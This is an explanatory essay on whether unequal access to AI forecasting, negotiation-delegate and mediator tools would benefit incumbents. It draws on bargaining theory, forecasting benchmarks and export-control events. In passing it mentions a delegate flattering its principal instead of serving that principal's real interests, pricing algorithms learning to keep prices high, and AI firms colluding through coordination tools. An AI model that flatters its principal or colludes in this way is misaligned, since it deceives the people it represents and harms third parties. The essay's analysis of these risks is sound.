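# Unequal access to AI forecasting, analysis and negotiation tools: would those already powerful gain most?

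## What are these tools, and why does it matter who has them?

Several kinds of AI system can now help people prepare for a negotiation, or conduct it for them. Sensemaking tools help a user understand a situation and what may follow from it by making forecasts, playing out scenarios and analysing public information about other actors. An AI delegate is an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision) whose job is to negotiate in one party's interests. A neutral mediator is an AI system that takes input from all the parties and proposes deals without favouring any of them.

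These tools vary in quality, and the best may be expensive to build and run. The access gap is the difference, at a given moment, between the best tool one party can use and the best tool another can use. People who worry about this gap are mostly concerned about incumbents, meaning actors that already have an advantage in money, information or position, such as the leading AI laboratories, wealthy states and large firms. Many hope that AI will help states, companies and citizens reach fair agreements. If incumbents negotiate with much better tools than the other parties have, agreements could favour incumbents even more. How much more depends on how bargaining works, which a small invented example can illustrate.

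### A supply agreement between two states

A small state mines a metal that a large state's factories need, and the two governments are negotiating the price of a year's output. The small state spends $80 million to mine and ship that output, and it has no other buyer. The large state could buy the same amount from a more distant supplier for $110 million.

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. The small state would leave the ore in the ground and earn nothing, and the large state would pay the distant supplier. The outside option sets a party's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept. So the small state will not sell for less than $80 million, and the large state will not pay more than $110 million. The $30 million between those figures is the surplus, their combined gain from a deal. Any price in between leaves both better off, but every extra million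 for one comes from the other. At $95 million they share the surplus equally.

They may well not share it equally. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains that the more patient side takes the larger share, because the side in a hurry will give up money to finish sooner. Poor countries are usually in more of a hurry, which is Muthoo's explanation of why rich countries often do better in trade talks, even though both gain from the deal.

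In Muthoo's model, a better outside option helps a side only if it beats the deal that side would get anyway. Say a third country now offers the small state $90 million. If the two sides are equally patient, the price stays at $95 million, because the small state would not leave for less and the large state knows it. Only an offer above $95 million raises the price, and then the large state just has to match it. This assumes that each side can see the other's position, but real negotiators hide their limits and hint at better alternatives than they have. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's page on the *reservation price* calls working out the other party's limit the key to knowing how far to push, so a tool that estimates that limit well is worth money.

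### What each tool takes in and gives back

Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle the arrival of advanced AI, has published unusually concrete descriptions of these systems. Its *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness cover the sensemaking tools.

An automated forecaster takes a question in ordinary language, such as the small state's trade ministry might ask about whether the metal will be scarce next year. The tool turns that into questions with checkable answers (will the average price pass a certain figure by December?), looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent information, and gives probabilities with an explanation. These tools are compared with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Forethought judged in February 2026 that existing systems were already comparable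 to strong human forecasters. It also judged their calibration uneven, meaning that events they rate at 70 per cent do not reliably happen 70 per cent of the time, and noted that past frequencies are least helpful for some of the most important questions.

Scenario planning starts from a description of a situation and a possible move. The ministry might ask what would follow from signing an exclusive contract for ten years, or for three. The system identifies the main actors, simulates their decisions as if they were players in a role-playing game, and uses a "game master" model to judge what each decision leads to. After hundreds of runs, it reports how often each outcome occurred and which decisions affected it most. As Forethought concedes, nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A biased game master would also distort every run. The results are therefore more useful for finding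 outcomes the ministry had missed than for predicting which one will happen.

Some tools automatically analyze public information, such as news items and official statements. Forethought calls this OSINT, the intelligence services' term for open-source intelligence. Suppose the large state's trade minister announces that talks with the distant supplier are well advanced. The tool compares the announcement with a database of that government's past actions and publications, then produces about a page on the likely motives and what the statement implies about facts that aren't public. For the small state, the useful part is an estimate of whether the minister is bluffing.

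Large organisations and intelligence agencies already pay people to forecast, analyse and negotiate, so cheap software that does the same work might help small states more than large ones. But large states can feed information from their secret sources into the same software. Forethought expects actors with private information to keep a big advantage, and expects automated analysis to make everyone more selective about what they reveal.

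An AI delegate goes further and negotiates for its principal, the party it represents. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the delegate reads the background documents, asks the principal what matters most, chooses a strategy and negotiates. It then returns with a proposed deal and explains what the principal would have to give up to get more. It checks with the principal before making any important choice on which it cannot predict the principal's view. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining among several players, distinguishes delegates from AI advisers and coaches, whose proposals a person can still change before the other players see them. A delegate's proposals don't go through that review, and Forethought considers it an unsolved problem to make a system pursue its principal's real interests when flattery would please the principal more.

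A trusted third party would run the neutral mediator, which would take in what each side won't tell the other and search for terms both would accept. If one government would accept as little as $80 million and the other would pay as much as $110 million, the mediator could propose $95 million without disclosing either figure. This addresses a problem with secrecy in negotiation. Muthoo points out that when one side knows something relevant that the other does not, the two can fail to strike a deal that would have benefited both.

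The parties can also lie to the mediator. Mathematical impossibility results imply that lying will sometimes benefit a party unless the mediator gives up many good deals. Forethought therefore aims only for a design in which lying rarely helps, helps little, or helps at times the parties can hardly predict. It says the security that high-stakes talks would need does not exist yet.

### The hope

Most negotiations concern more than price, which leaves room for both sides to do better. Suppose a promise to keep buying for ten years is worth $14 million a year to the small state, which could borrow against it, and costs the large state $4 million a year in lost flexibility. Adding the promise raises the surplus from $30 million to $40 million, and at a price of $86 million each side gains $20 million instead of $15 million. Two tired delegations arguing over tonnage might never find that trade,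 but a pair of delegates and a mediator could quite possibly find it if they were able to compare thousands of packages and hear what each government privately cares about.

Forethought thinks people miss many such trades and waste a great deal in conflicts that benefit nobody. Its series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes a future in which negotiation tools find win-win deals and many more people have access to foresight. When many people have similar analyses, it is also harder to exploit what others do not know. The minister's bluff is pointless if the small state, the newspapers and the large state's own opposition can all quickly see through it.

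The same tools could also narrow existing inequalities. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and consultants now give mainly to the wealthy. By the same reasoning, a ministry with six negotiators might gain more from a good negotiating agent than a ministry with six hundred.

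### The worry

Forethought argues that sensemaking tools are most likely to do good if access to them is broad. It warns that access could turn out narrow if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. The actors who can afford the strongest foresight could then use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others, so that the "rich get richer". If the gains from extra spending flatten out early, a small state could buy nearly the best forecast available for a modest sum, but if they continue, a state with a treasury a hundred times larger could buy a real advantage in every round of talks.

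Some actors could also get coordination tools earlier or in better versions. Forethought expects that tools needing a lot of inference compute, such as automated negotiation, would favour wealthy actors by default. It treats unequal access mainly as an adoption problem, with governments and the wider public likely to adopt the tools more slowly than businesses.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) sort unequal access to AI agents into three dimensions. They write mainly about people and organisations, but say that similar dynamics extend to competition between states.

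Availability is whether an actor can use an agent at all. It depends on law, price, language, skill and the scaffold, which is the software around an AI model that directs its searches, splits up its work and combines its answers. A ministry may subscribe to an excellent model and still lack a working AI negotiator because nobody there can build the scaffold.

Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, its connections to databases and other tools, and its disposition. An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service. These aspects of quality can change independently. For example, intelligence might become cheap while the shipping databases a metals negotiator needs stay expensive.

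Quantity is how many agents an actor can run. The large state could have a hundred agents work on the same talks, each exploring a different package. Quantity can make up for quality to some degree, since several ordinary agents sometimes outperform one better agent. But Sharp and colleagues note that the benefit of adding agents can fall sharply when they are all alike. A hundred copies with the same blind spot would all miss the same things, so they would be less useful than a hundred different negotiators.

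Sharp and colleagues also argue that delegates differ from earlier technologies. A user with many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a better tool, and the agents compete with one another directly, whereas a better spreadsheet in one ministry doesn't affect the spreadsheet in another. When two delegates bargain over a price, any gain for one user is a loss for the other. Some of this is familiar, since trading programs have bid against each other for years, and Sharp and colleagues cite research on pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high. The range of dealings that software can now take over seems new. The argument is still mostly untested. Sharp and colleagues describe automated negotiation as largely unmeasured and ask for controlled contests between stronger and weaker agents.

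### The chain of claims

The fear that unequal tools would mostly reward the powerful combines four claims, and a fifth concerns remedies. Any of them could be false.

1. Incumbents get the best tools first. Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's important in AI for epistemics* expects leading AI companies and governments to have a big advantage, because they will have the most advanced models. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that as AI takes over the work of building such tools, the best builders may be whoever has the deepest pockets. It also makes a point on the other side, about software that tracks misinformation: computing power is spread more evenly than editorial judgement and expertise. A small state can rent processors more easily than it can recruit fifty seasoned analysts.

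2. Better tools win better terms. This sounds obvious and needs testing all the same. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on supply-chain bargaining, found that giving the buyer a more capable model did not necessarily get the buyer more. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which tried five AI models, the buyer took the larger share when the seller was the better-informed party, the reverse of what game theory predicts.

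3. The lead lasts long enough to matter. The access lag is the time until a capability first held by a few becomes available to others. Even a lag of six months could do lasting harm if the two states sign a twenty-year contract during it. A lead might also feed itself: Forethought worries about actors who turn better information into money or political power and use the proceeds to stay ahead.

4. The losses to others exceed their share of the new gains. Before the tools arrived, the small state gained $15 million from an even split. With the ten-year promise in the deal there is $40 million to divide. If the large state's delegate wins 60 per cent of it, the small state gets $16 million and is slightly ahead. If the delegate wins 70 per cent, the small state gets $12 million and would have done better in a world without any of these tools. It would still sign, because no deal leaves it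 with nothing. Losses can also fall on people outside the room, as when AI companies use coordination tools to collude against everyone else, a danger that Forethought names.

5. Provision or rules could change the result. Governments might guarantee everyone a tool of some minimum quality, which is baseline provision, or restrict what a stronger delegate may do to a weaker one. Sharp and colleagues think universal access a promising threshold, though they warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. A guaranteed minimum would help a small state whose own tool is poor. It would do much less for a small state whose tool is perfectly good and whose opponent's is better.

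## Who gets the best tools first?

Forecasting tools are the easiest of the three to compare, because events eventually show whose probabilities were more accurate. A negotiating agent's result depends heavily on the other party, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a ministry's software interpreted a rival's speech correctly. Forecasting is therefore the best place to test the first claim in the chain, that incumbents get the best tools before anyone else. Testing it requires knowing which forecasters are best and who can use them.

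### How good are the best forecasters?

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

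ForecastBench applies a version of this score, adjusted for the difficulty of each question, to hundreds of AI systems. Half of its questions concern data series such as share prices and interest rates, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the current price is already the crowd's forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the start-up Cassi AI led, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions alone, Cassi's score was also the first by an AI system to pass the superforecasters' median.

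"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The Forecasting Research Institute's test gave p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, so the data are consistent with people and machines being equally accurate, but also with a modest difference. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. The institute covers the years since with a statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

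The sharpest reply, *Not So Fast*, came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer. The company points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas forecasters normally do better in teams. It also objects to the questions, including a "market question" about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is not the sort of thing its clients ask. It suspects that AI systems copied market prices, which ForecastBench shows to entrants. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market trackers.

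The objection that forecasting tools copy market prices matters for unequal access. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices that entrants could see. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both could see the price. On an index where answering 50 per cent to every question scores 50, the institute's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by repeating the price.

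Anyone with a browser can see market prices for free, so on questions that a busy market already covers, the best AI forecaster gives its owner only a small advantage over the public. Markets seldom cover the questions negotiators face. No market trades on whether a particular trade minister would accept $86 million and a ten-year promise, for example, so a tool forecasting the answer has no market price to draw on. ForecastBench's headline result is weaker evidence about how well tools handle such questions than it first appears.

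The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a comparison that uses fresher human forecasts. Each season ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as a field of bots, and a team of the ten best bots is scored head to head against the professionals. The professionals get three days for each question and can read one another's comments, while the bots get an hour and a half. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points a question. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) put the deficit at 1.25 points by spring 2026, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) put it at 0.26.

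On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened. If the professionals gave 70 per cent to an event that then occurred, a 20-point deficit means the bots gave it about 57 per cent, and a 0.26-point deficit means they gave it 69.8 per cent. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94 per cent of the time. Good Judgment's July post cited the professionals' large lead at Metaculus as evidence for its side, which was fair given the seasons then available but is now out of date.

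Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, a much wider gap than for the team of ten bots, so a few good forecasters are better than many mediocre ones.

The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season, has produced similar results. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that July in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent contests.

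The questions in these competitions are mostly about whether something will happen. A negotiator more often wants to know what will happen under a given condition, such as whether the other side will walk out if an exclusivity clause is refused. About a year before Alexander wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) in November, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but still fell short of top superforecasters. So AI had roughly matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but its ability to answer the harder conditional ones, which matter more in bargaining, was less certain.

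### How a specialised forecaster works

Many of the leading systems start from AI models that anyone can rent. Their owners mainly add the scaffold, and sometimes extra data or training. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, has given an unusually full account of its system. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with three parts. Suppose the small state's trade ministry asks such a system whether the average price of its metal will pass a certain figure by December.

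The system first runs several agents separately. Each agent chooses what to look up in a news database, uses what it reads to choose its next search, and then writes down its reasoning and a probability. One agent might find a strike at a smelter that the others miss, while another might start from the wrong historical frequency and never correct it. The system needs several runs because differences like these make single runs vary a good deal.

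A supervisor agent then reads all the reasoning, looks for points on which the agents disagree, and runs new searches to settle them. For example, it might check whether the smelter strike is over. It then produces a combined probability. When the Bridgewater team instead had the model simply weigh the forecasts and give a final one, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse than a plain average.

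The last part is a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities away from 50 per cent. Language models often give a probability of about 60 per cent when 85 would be right. In its simplest form, the correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of 2 would square the odds, so 60 per cent (odds of 3 to 2) would become 69 per cent (9 to 4), and 80 per cent (4 to 1) would become 94 per cent (16 to 1).

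Alur and colleagues found that the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, it did slightly worse than the market price, but a blend of the two beat the price alone. The blend's result is the more valuable one to a hedge fund because it means the system picked up information that the price lacked. Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview, from spring 2026, discounts claims of parity based on past questions with known answers, and the claim of parity with superforecasters mostly is. In such tests, a search may turn up an article from after the event. The Bridgewater team built a filter for these leaks and ran a small live test, in which its system was competitive with the markets.

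### Who can use them, and on what terms?

Any competent programmer can now copy the outline of Bridgewater's design, but the finished system is harder to obtain. A fund that trades on its forecasts has little reason to share them, and Alur and colleagues themselves note that widely available AI forecasters could make financial markets harder to predict.

At the open end, FutureSearch sells forecasts to anyone who signs up, and programs can request them automatically. It offers $20 of free credit and plans at $20 and $99 a month. In July 2026, Alexander asked it whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. In August, FutureTools (2026), a directory of AI products, listed the price as 15 cents to $2 a question, depending on how much effort the customer wants. At either price, a ministry could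 ask a hundred questions for less than it costs to fly one official to the talks. Another company, Lightning Rod, also offers its forecasting model to outside programmers.

Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Cup, was much harder to get. Its lead investor, Agarwal (2026), wrote in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* on 30 July that the product was in early access, with pilots at some of the largest hedge funds, a major alternative asset manager and a global financial data company. Preseen's two founders could not keep up with demand. Preseen publishes some forecasts on its website, but it chooses which questions to show. A small state's ministry would want its own questions answered, and would not want the large state to read the results.

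Preseen also has data that a subscription to a general chatbot doesn't include. Agarwal describes software that gathers procurement records, satellite images, diplomatic flight patterns and enrolments at international schools. In December 2025, according to Agarwal, it flagged unusual Russian flight activity before any public report of it. As an investor, Agarwal has good reason to praise the product, and one anecdote is weak evidence of how often such signals are useful. Still, this kind of data could preserve a lead after everyone has access to an equally capable model.

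Other companies are also aiming first at organisations with money. Mantic, whose bot was fifth in the summer Cup on 20 August, planned to supply businesses and governments, according to UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025). Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) lists the trading firm DRW among Mantic's early investors. Sooth Labs was raising about $50 million in April 2026 to forecast political and market events for businesses, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026).

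The terms of use for the top systems on ForecastBench are unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement explains how Cassi's system works (it breaks a question into smaller ones, searches, filters the results and combines several models), but gives no terms for it or for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. Developers can appear on the leaderboard without offering their systems for sale. One entrant that also outranked the superforecasters on market questions was anonymous.

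On two forecasting questions, customers who had only the system on open sale to anybody with a payment card would probably have lost little. When Alexander put the question about respiratory infections to both companies, FutureSearch gave 7 per cent and Preseen 8.8, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10. On the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, the two systems gave 1 and 2.2 per cent. Two questions prove very little, and systems can agree and both be wrong, but these answers would have led to the same decision in most cases.

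### How far behind is everyone else?

Many people will never buy a specialised forecaster and will just ask the chatbot they already have. Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, so an ordinary chatbot would take about that long to match today's specialised systems. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points a question, while plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, plain models would close the gap in about six months to a year.

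In July 2026, several people in the field told Alexander that nine months was already too low. By November his estimate was about six months, and he expected ordinary chatbots to match top humans by the end of the year. The nine-month figure comes from tournament scores and the six-month figure from a blogger's reading of the field, so the lag may not have narrowed. Either lag is much shorter than the years between, for example, a new fighter aircraft and its export version.

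This is also a lag in accuracy, which can be longer than the wait for access. As long as specialised systems are on open sale, users can buy them today. The people who wait six months or more are those who don't know such systems exist, cannot pay, or have no procedure for buying software from a small start-up. Government departments often lack such a procedure.

The best evidence that people don't need to be rich to have a first-rate forecaster comes from the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, where hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots, including two of the top three. The winner, GreeneiBot2, used rented AI models and commercial news and search services that anyone can subscribe to. Wilson found no clear differences among the top ten bots' scores, and no search provider proved clearly better than the rest. The best bot with openly available code, which anyone may copy and modify, came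 eleventh out of 173.

Spending more on running the models did improve their scores. Metaculus entered eight models twice, once with standard reasoning and once with a setting that lets the model reason for longer. The longer setting scored higher in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with it and 4.56 without, a large gap by the tournament's standards. This gives some support to the fear that accuracy will go to whoever can afford the most inference compute. But the sums were small enough for any ministry to afford. In a Metaculus survey the previous autumn, the top fifteen prize-winners spent about $1.40 a question, against 50 cents in the bottom half.

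The hobbyists' success is limited as evidence because they are skilled programmers with time to spare. All of the ten best bot makers who answered the organisers' survey used a recent OpenAI model, so they depended on a laboratory's willingness to sell. Scaffolding also seems to matter more than it used to. Even as chatbots improved, Metaculus's best plain bot fell from second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th out of 134 in the autumn and 18th out of 173 the following spring, so someone who relies on a chatbot alone is falling behind competitors.

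A $50,000 prize pool attracts people for whom that is a lot of money, but a hedge fund with a better forecaster would gain almost nothing by entering the tournament and might reveal something about its methods. The questions were also about public events, and entrants worked mainly from public sources. Hobbyists have shown that they can match the best publicly visible systems on such questions, but no public tournament will test whether they could match a system that draws on a large state's customs data and diplomatic cables.

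Private facts can make a forecast much more precise. FutureSearch's *Forecast* documentation page describes a question about how many subscribers a company would have if it held or raised its price. Without any background on the company, the forecast for holding the price ranged from 660 to 22,000 subscribers. The same tool narrowed the range to between 1,900 and 2,480 when given two sentences from the company about its current subscribers, monthly cancellations and new customers. In a negotiation, private facts can help either side. A small state knows its own mines better than any foreign government does, but a large state with an intelligence service can find out a good deal about them.

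### Laboratories and governments

Forecasting leaderboards rank only the systems that someone has entered, so they may not include the best ones. The leading AI laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and their staff can use new models before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a review for models as they move from research to staff use and then to release. Part of this lead comes from the need to test models before the public gets them. Even so, a laboratory negotiating over a data centre or a government licence could consult a better model than the other side can buy.

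Sometimes a laboratory chooses which outsiders get a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Other customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. The safeguards were aimed at hacking, so they presumably made little difference to someone who wanted help with a metals contract.

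General sale lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a companion model, Mythos 5, as Arab News reported in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, the company shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

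The Commerce Department also authorised release to specific trusted partners, so both the government and the company were now deciding who got access first. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The interruption lasted at most eighteen days, and Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. An interruption of that length could be serious in the last week of a negotiation, though it would be a nuisance in a year-long one.

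The law firm Greenberg Traurig traces the government's worry to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity work, which had nothing to do with negotiation. But if the government distrusts those safeguards, it cannot keep a general-purpose model's hacking abilities from being exported without also blocking its negotiating abilities. A foreign ministry that had built its negotiating software on Fable 5 would have lost both overnight. It could not have read the order either, because the government did not publish it, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

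The precedent may outlast the order. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order extended laws about transferring sensitive technology to people who only use a model on someone else's computers. A customer abroad who types a question into a website receives no blueprint and no copy of the software. If that use still counts as an export, access to the best American tools depends on American foreign policy, and the United States could be the party the customer is negotiating with.

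The United States government can also limit access to AI tools by controlling chip exports. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects press reports, summarised an article in The Verge in November on Nvidia's decision to stop sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules. Washington was trying to keep computing power from China, but the four countries lost a supply of chips as a result. A state without chips can still rent a model from abroad, but it then depends on the seller's government for access to both the chips and the model.

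Wealthy states do not always get what their own companies build. In March 2026, three months before the export order, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step that keeps a company out of defence work. The department may then have found it harder to use an American laboratory's best model than an ordinary business did. Incumbents include several actors with different interests, and a laboratory that gets a tool early may not share it with its own government.

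Much of what governments have is hidden from the public. Intelligence agencies do not publish the accuracy of forecasting systems that run on classified networks, and no outside tournament could reproduce the information those systems use. Secret sources could put a large state ahead even if its model were no better than the one a hobbyist rents.

### What have early users done with them?

Public evidence that some people get these tools early is far better than evidence that they use them successfully in negotiations. The best-documented use of a forecasting lead is trading. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to Agarwal. Another start-up told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25 per cent, though luck could account for some of that. These people had better forecasts than those they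 traded against and took their money, which is similar to what people worry could happen in negotiations.

Prediction markets are an unusually easy place to profit from AI forecasting. Thousands of strangers offer bets at posted prices, which stay open until somebody takes them, and a bot can check hundreds of markets a week for mistakes. Even so, when Alexander asked the Preseen founder whether he could repeat his success, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Negotiations are harder to exploit because the other side can respond. A trade minister, for example, can refuse to sign, ask for more time or bring in another buyer.

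Selected organisations received Mythos Preview for software security. FutureTools lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as research customers of FutureSearch, a small forecasting company. The listing gives no purpose for the research, which could be help with strategy or test questions for the laboratories' own models.

None of these accounts documents a laboratory, government or large firm using early access to a model to plan against a rival or negotiate better terms. The second half of the claim about incumbents therefore lacks direct evidence, though the first half has some. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such use doesn't happen, because a government that had out-negotiated a neighbour with a better model would have good reason not to announce it, and companies usually keep their bargaining methods confidential.

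The clearest example of a forecaster applied to bargaining is in FutureSearch's public documentation. The forecaster estimates the chance that the seller of a house near Melbourne, listed at $575,000, would accept various offers within three weeks. It gives an offer of $566,000 with settlement in 90 days a 48 per cent chance. Adding $5,000 raises that to 59 per cent, while settling in 30 days at the original offer price raises it to 55 per cent. On those figures, the faster settlement raises the chance of acceptance about as much as offering another $3,200, and the buyer might be able to offer it at no cost.

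That is an attempt to estimate a reservation value, which the large state would also like to know about the small one. The documentation also suggests asking such questions about decisions by competitors, regulators and governments. It shows how a customer could use the tool before making an offer, but not that anyone has bought a house or a year's supply of metal for less.

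## How could a better tool win a better deal?

Software can improve a bargain by estimating what the seller of a house will accept. It might also find its user a better alternative to the deal, help the user hold out for longer, handle more issues at once, or find a deal that neither side had noticed. Some of these gains come at the other side's expense, while others come from making the deal worth more in total. Economists worked out much of this distinction decades before people had AI agents to negotiate for them.

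### An even split, and what upsets it

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed that two rational people who have the chance to bargain should each expect to gain what they would get from the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. In the ore talks, the seller's costs are $80 million and the buyer's limit is $110 million. At a price of $95 million, each side gains $15 million, and the product is 225 (15 × 15). At $100 million, the seller gains $20 million and the buyer gains $10 million, so the product falls to 200. When the parties can pay each other money, the formula always splits the total gain equally.

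The economist Rasmusen's intuition for even splits is that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks collapse, and so has less reason to be tough. But Nash assumed that the two sides have equal bargaining skill and that each fully knows the other's preferences. Unequal tools could make both assumptions false.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, argue that the no-deal point in this formula should be what each side gets while the talks drag on, and that an outside offer only sets a floor, as in Muthoo's version. Economists often treated an outside offer, such as the third country's $90 million, as the no-deal point itself, which would make the price $100 million, halfway between 90 and 110. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared the two predictions, and the floor prediction did well against the conventional one.

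So a tool that found the small state its $90 million buyer would protect it if the talks failed but would not move the price. A tool that found a buyer at $100 million would raise the price by $5 million. Income during a deadlock would raise the price even if it were small. If the tool found a way to earn $6 million from idle ore ships for as long as the talks were stuck, two equally patient sides would settle at $98 million.

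These results depend on how the talks work. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant, similar to quick dealing by telephone, in which a party can quit as soon as the other rejects its offer. A threat that the offer is final may then be believable, and the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. AI delegates that settle in seconds look more like telephone traders than ministers at a table, so a modest outside offer might affect their deals more.

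### Waiting longer

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Binmore and colleagues set out, adds the haggling that Nash's formula leaves out. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer one round later, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay makes any deal worth less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar next round is worth 95 cents now.

Let x be the share the first proposer takes, and y the share the second side would take if it were proposing. The second side can refuse and get y a round later, which is worth d2·y today, where d2 is its discount factor. The first side has to offer exactly that much, so 1 − x = d2·y. The same reasoning in reverse gives 1 − y = d1·x. Together the two equations give

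x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

If both discount factors are 0.95, the first proposer gets about 51 per cent, slightly more than half because it goes first. If the large state proposes first with a discount factor of 0.95, and the small state has 0.90 because it needs the revenue, the large state gets about 69 per cent, or $20.7 million of the $30 million. If the small state went first instead, it would still get only about 34 per cent.

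Faster software does not help much here. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears, but the large state still gets about 67 per cent because a month's delay hurts the small state more. A tool could help a government by finding a bridging loan that makes it less desperate. The large state could also use a tool to estimate how many weeks the small state's treasury can last. Where the other side can't see a government's finances, a delegate with orders to act patient might get some of the benefit of being patient. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that, in simulated talks, the patience written into the prompts influenced the split more than anything else the researchers varied.

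Patience matters less when people settle because they fear that talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) covers both impatience and this fear. Both sides face the same risk of collapse, so when that risk matters more than delay, their bargaining power becomes more equal and the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

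In another version of Rubinstein's model, each round costs each side a fixed sum, such as its negotiators' pay. The side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference in cost. Taken literally, this means that a ministry that replaced its delegation with a $200-a-day delegate would win the entire $30 million from a ministry still paying for a full delegation, which is not a realistic prediction. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that fairness and learning also shaped the outcome, and that players tended to refuse unfair offers.

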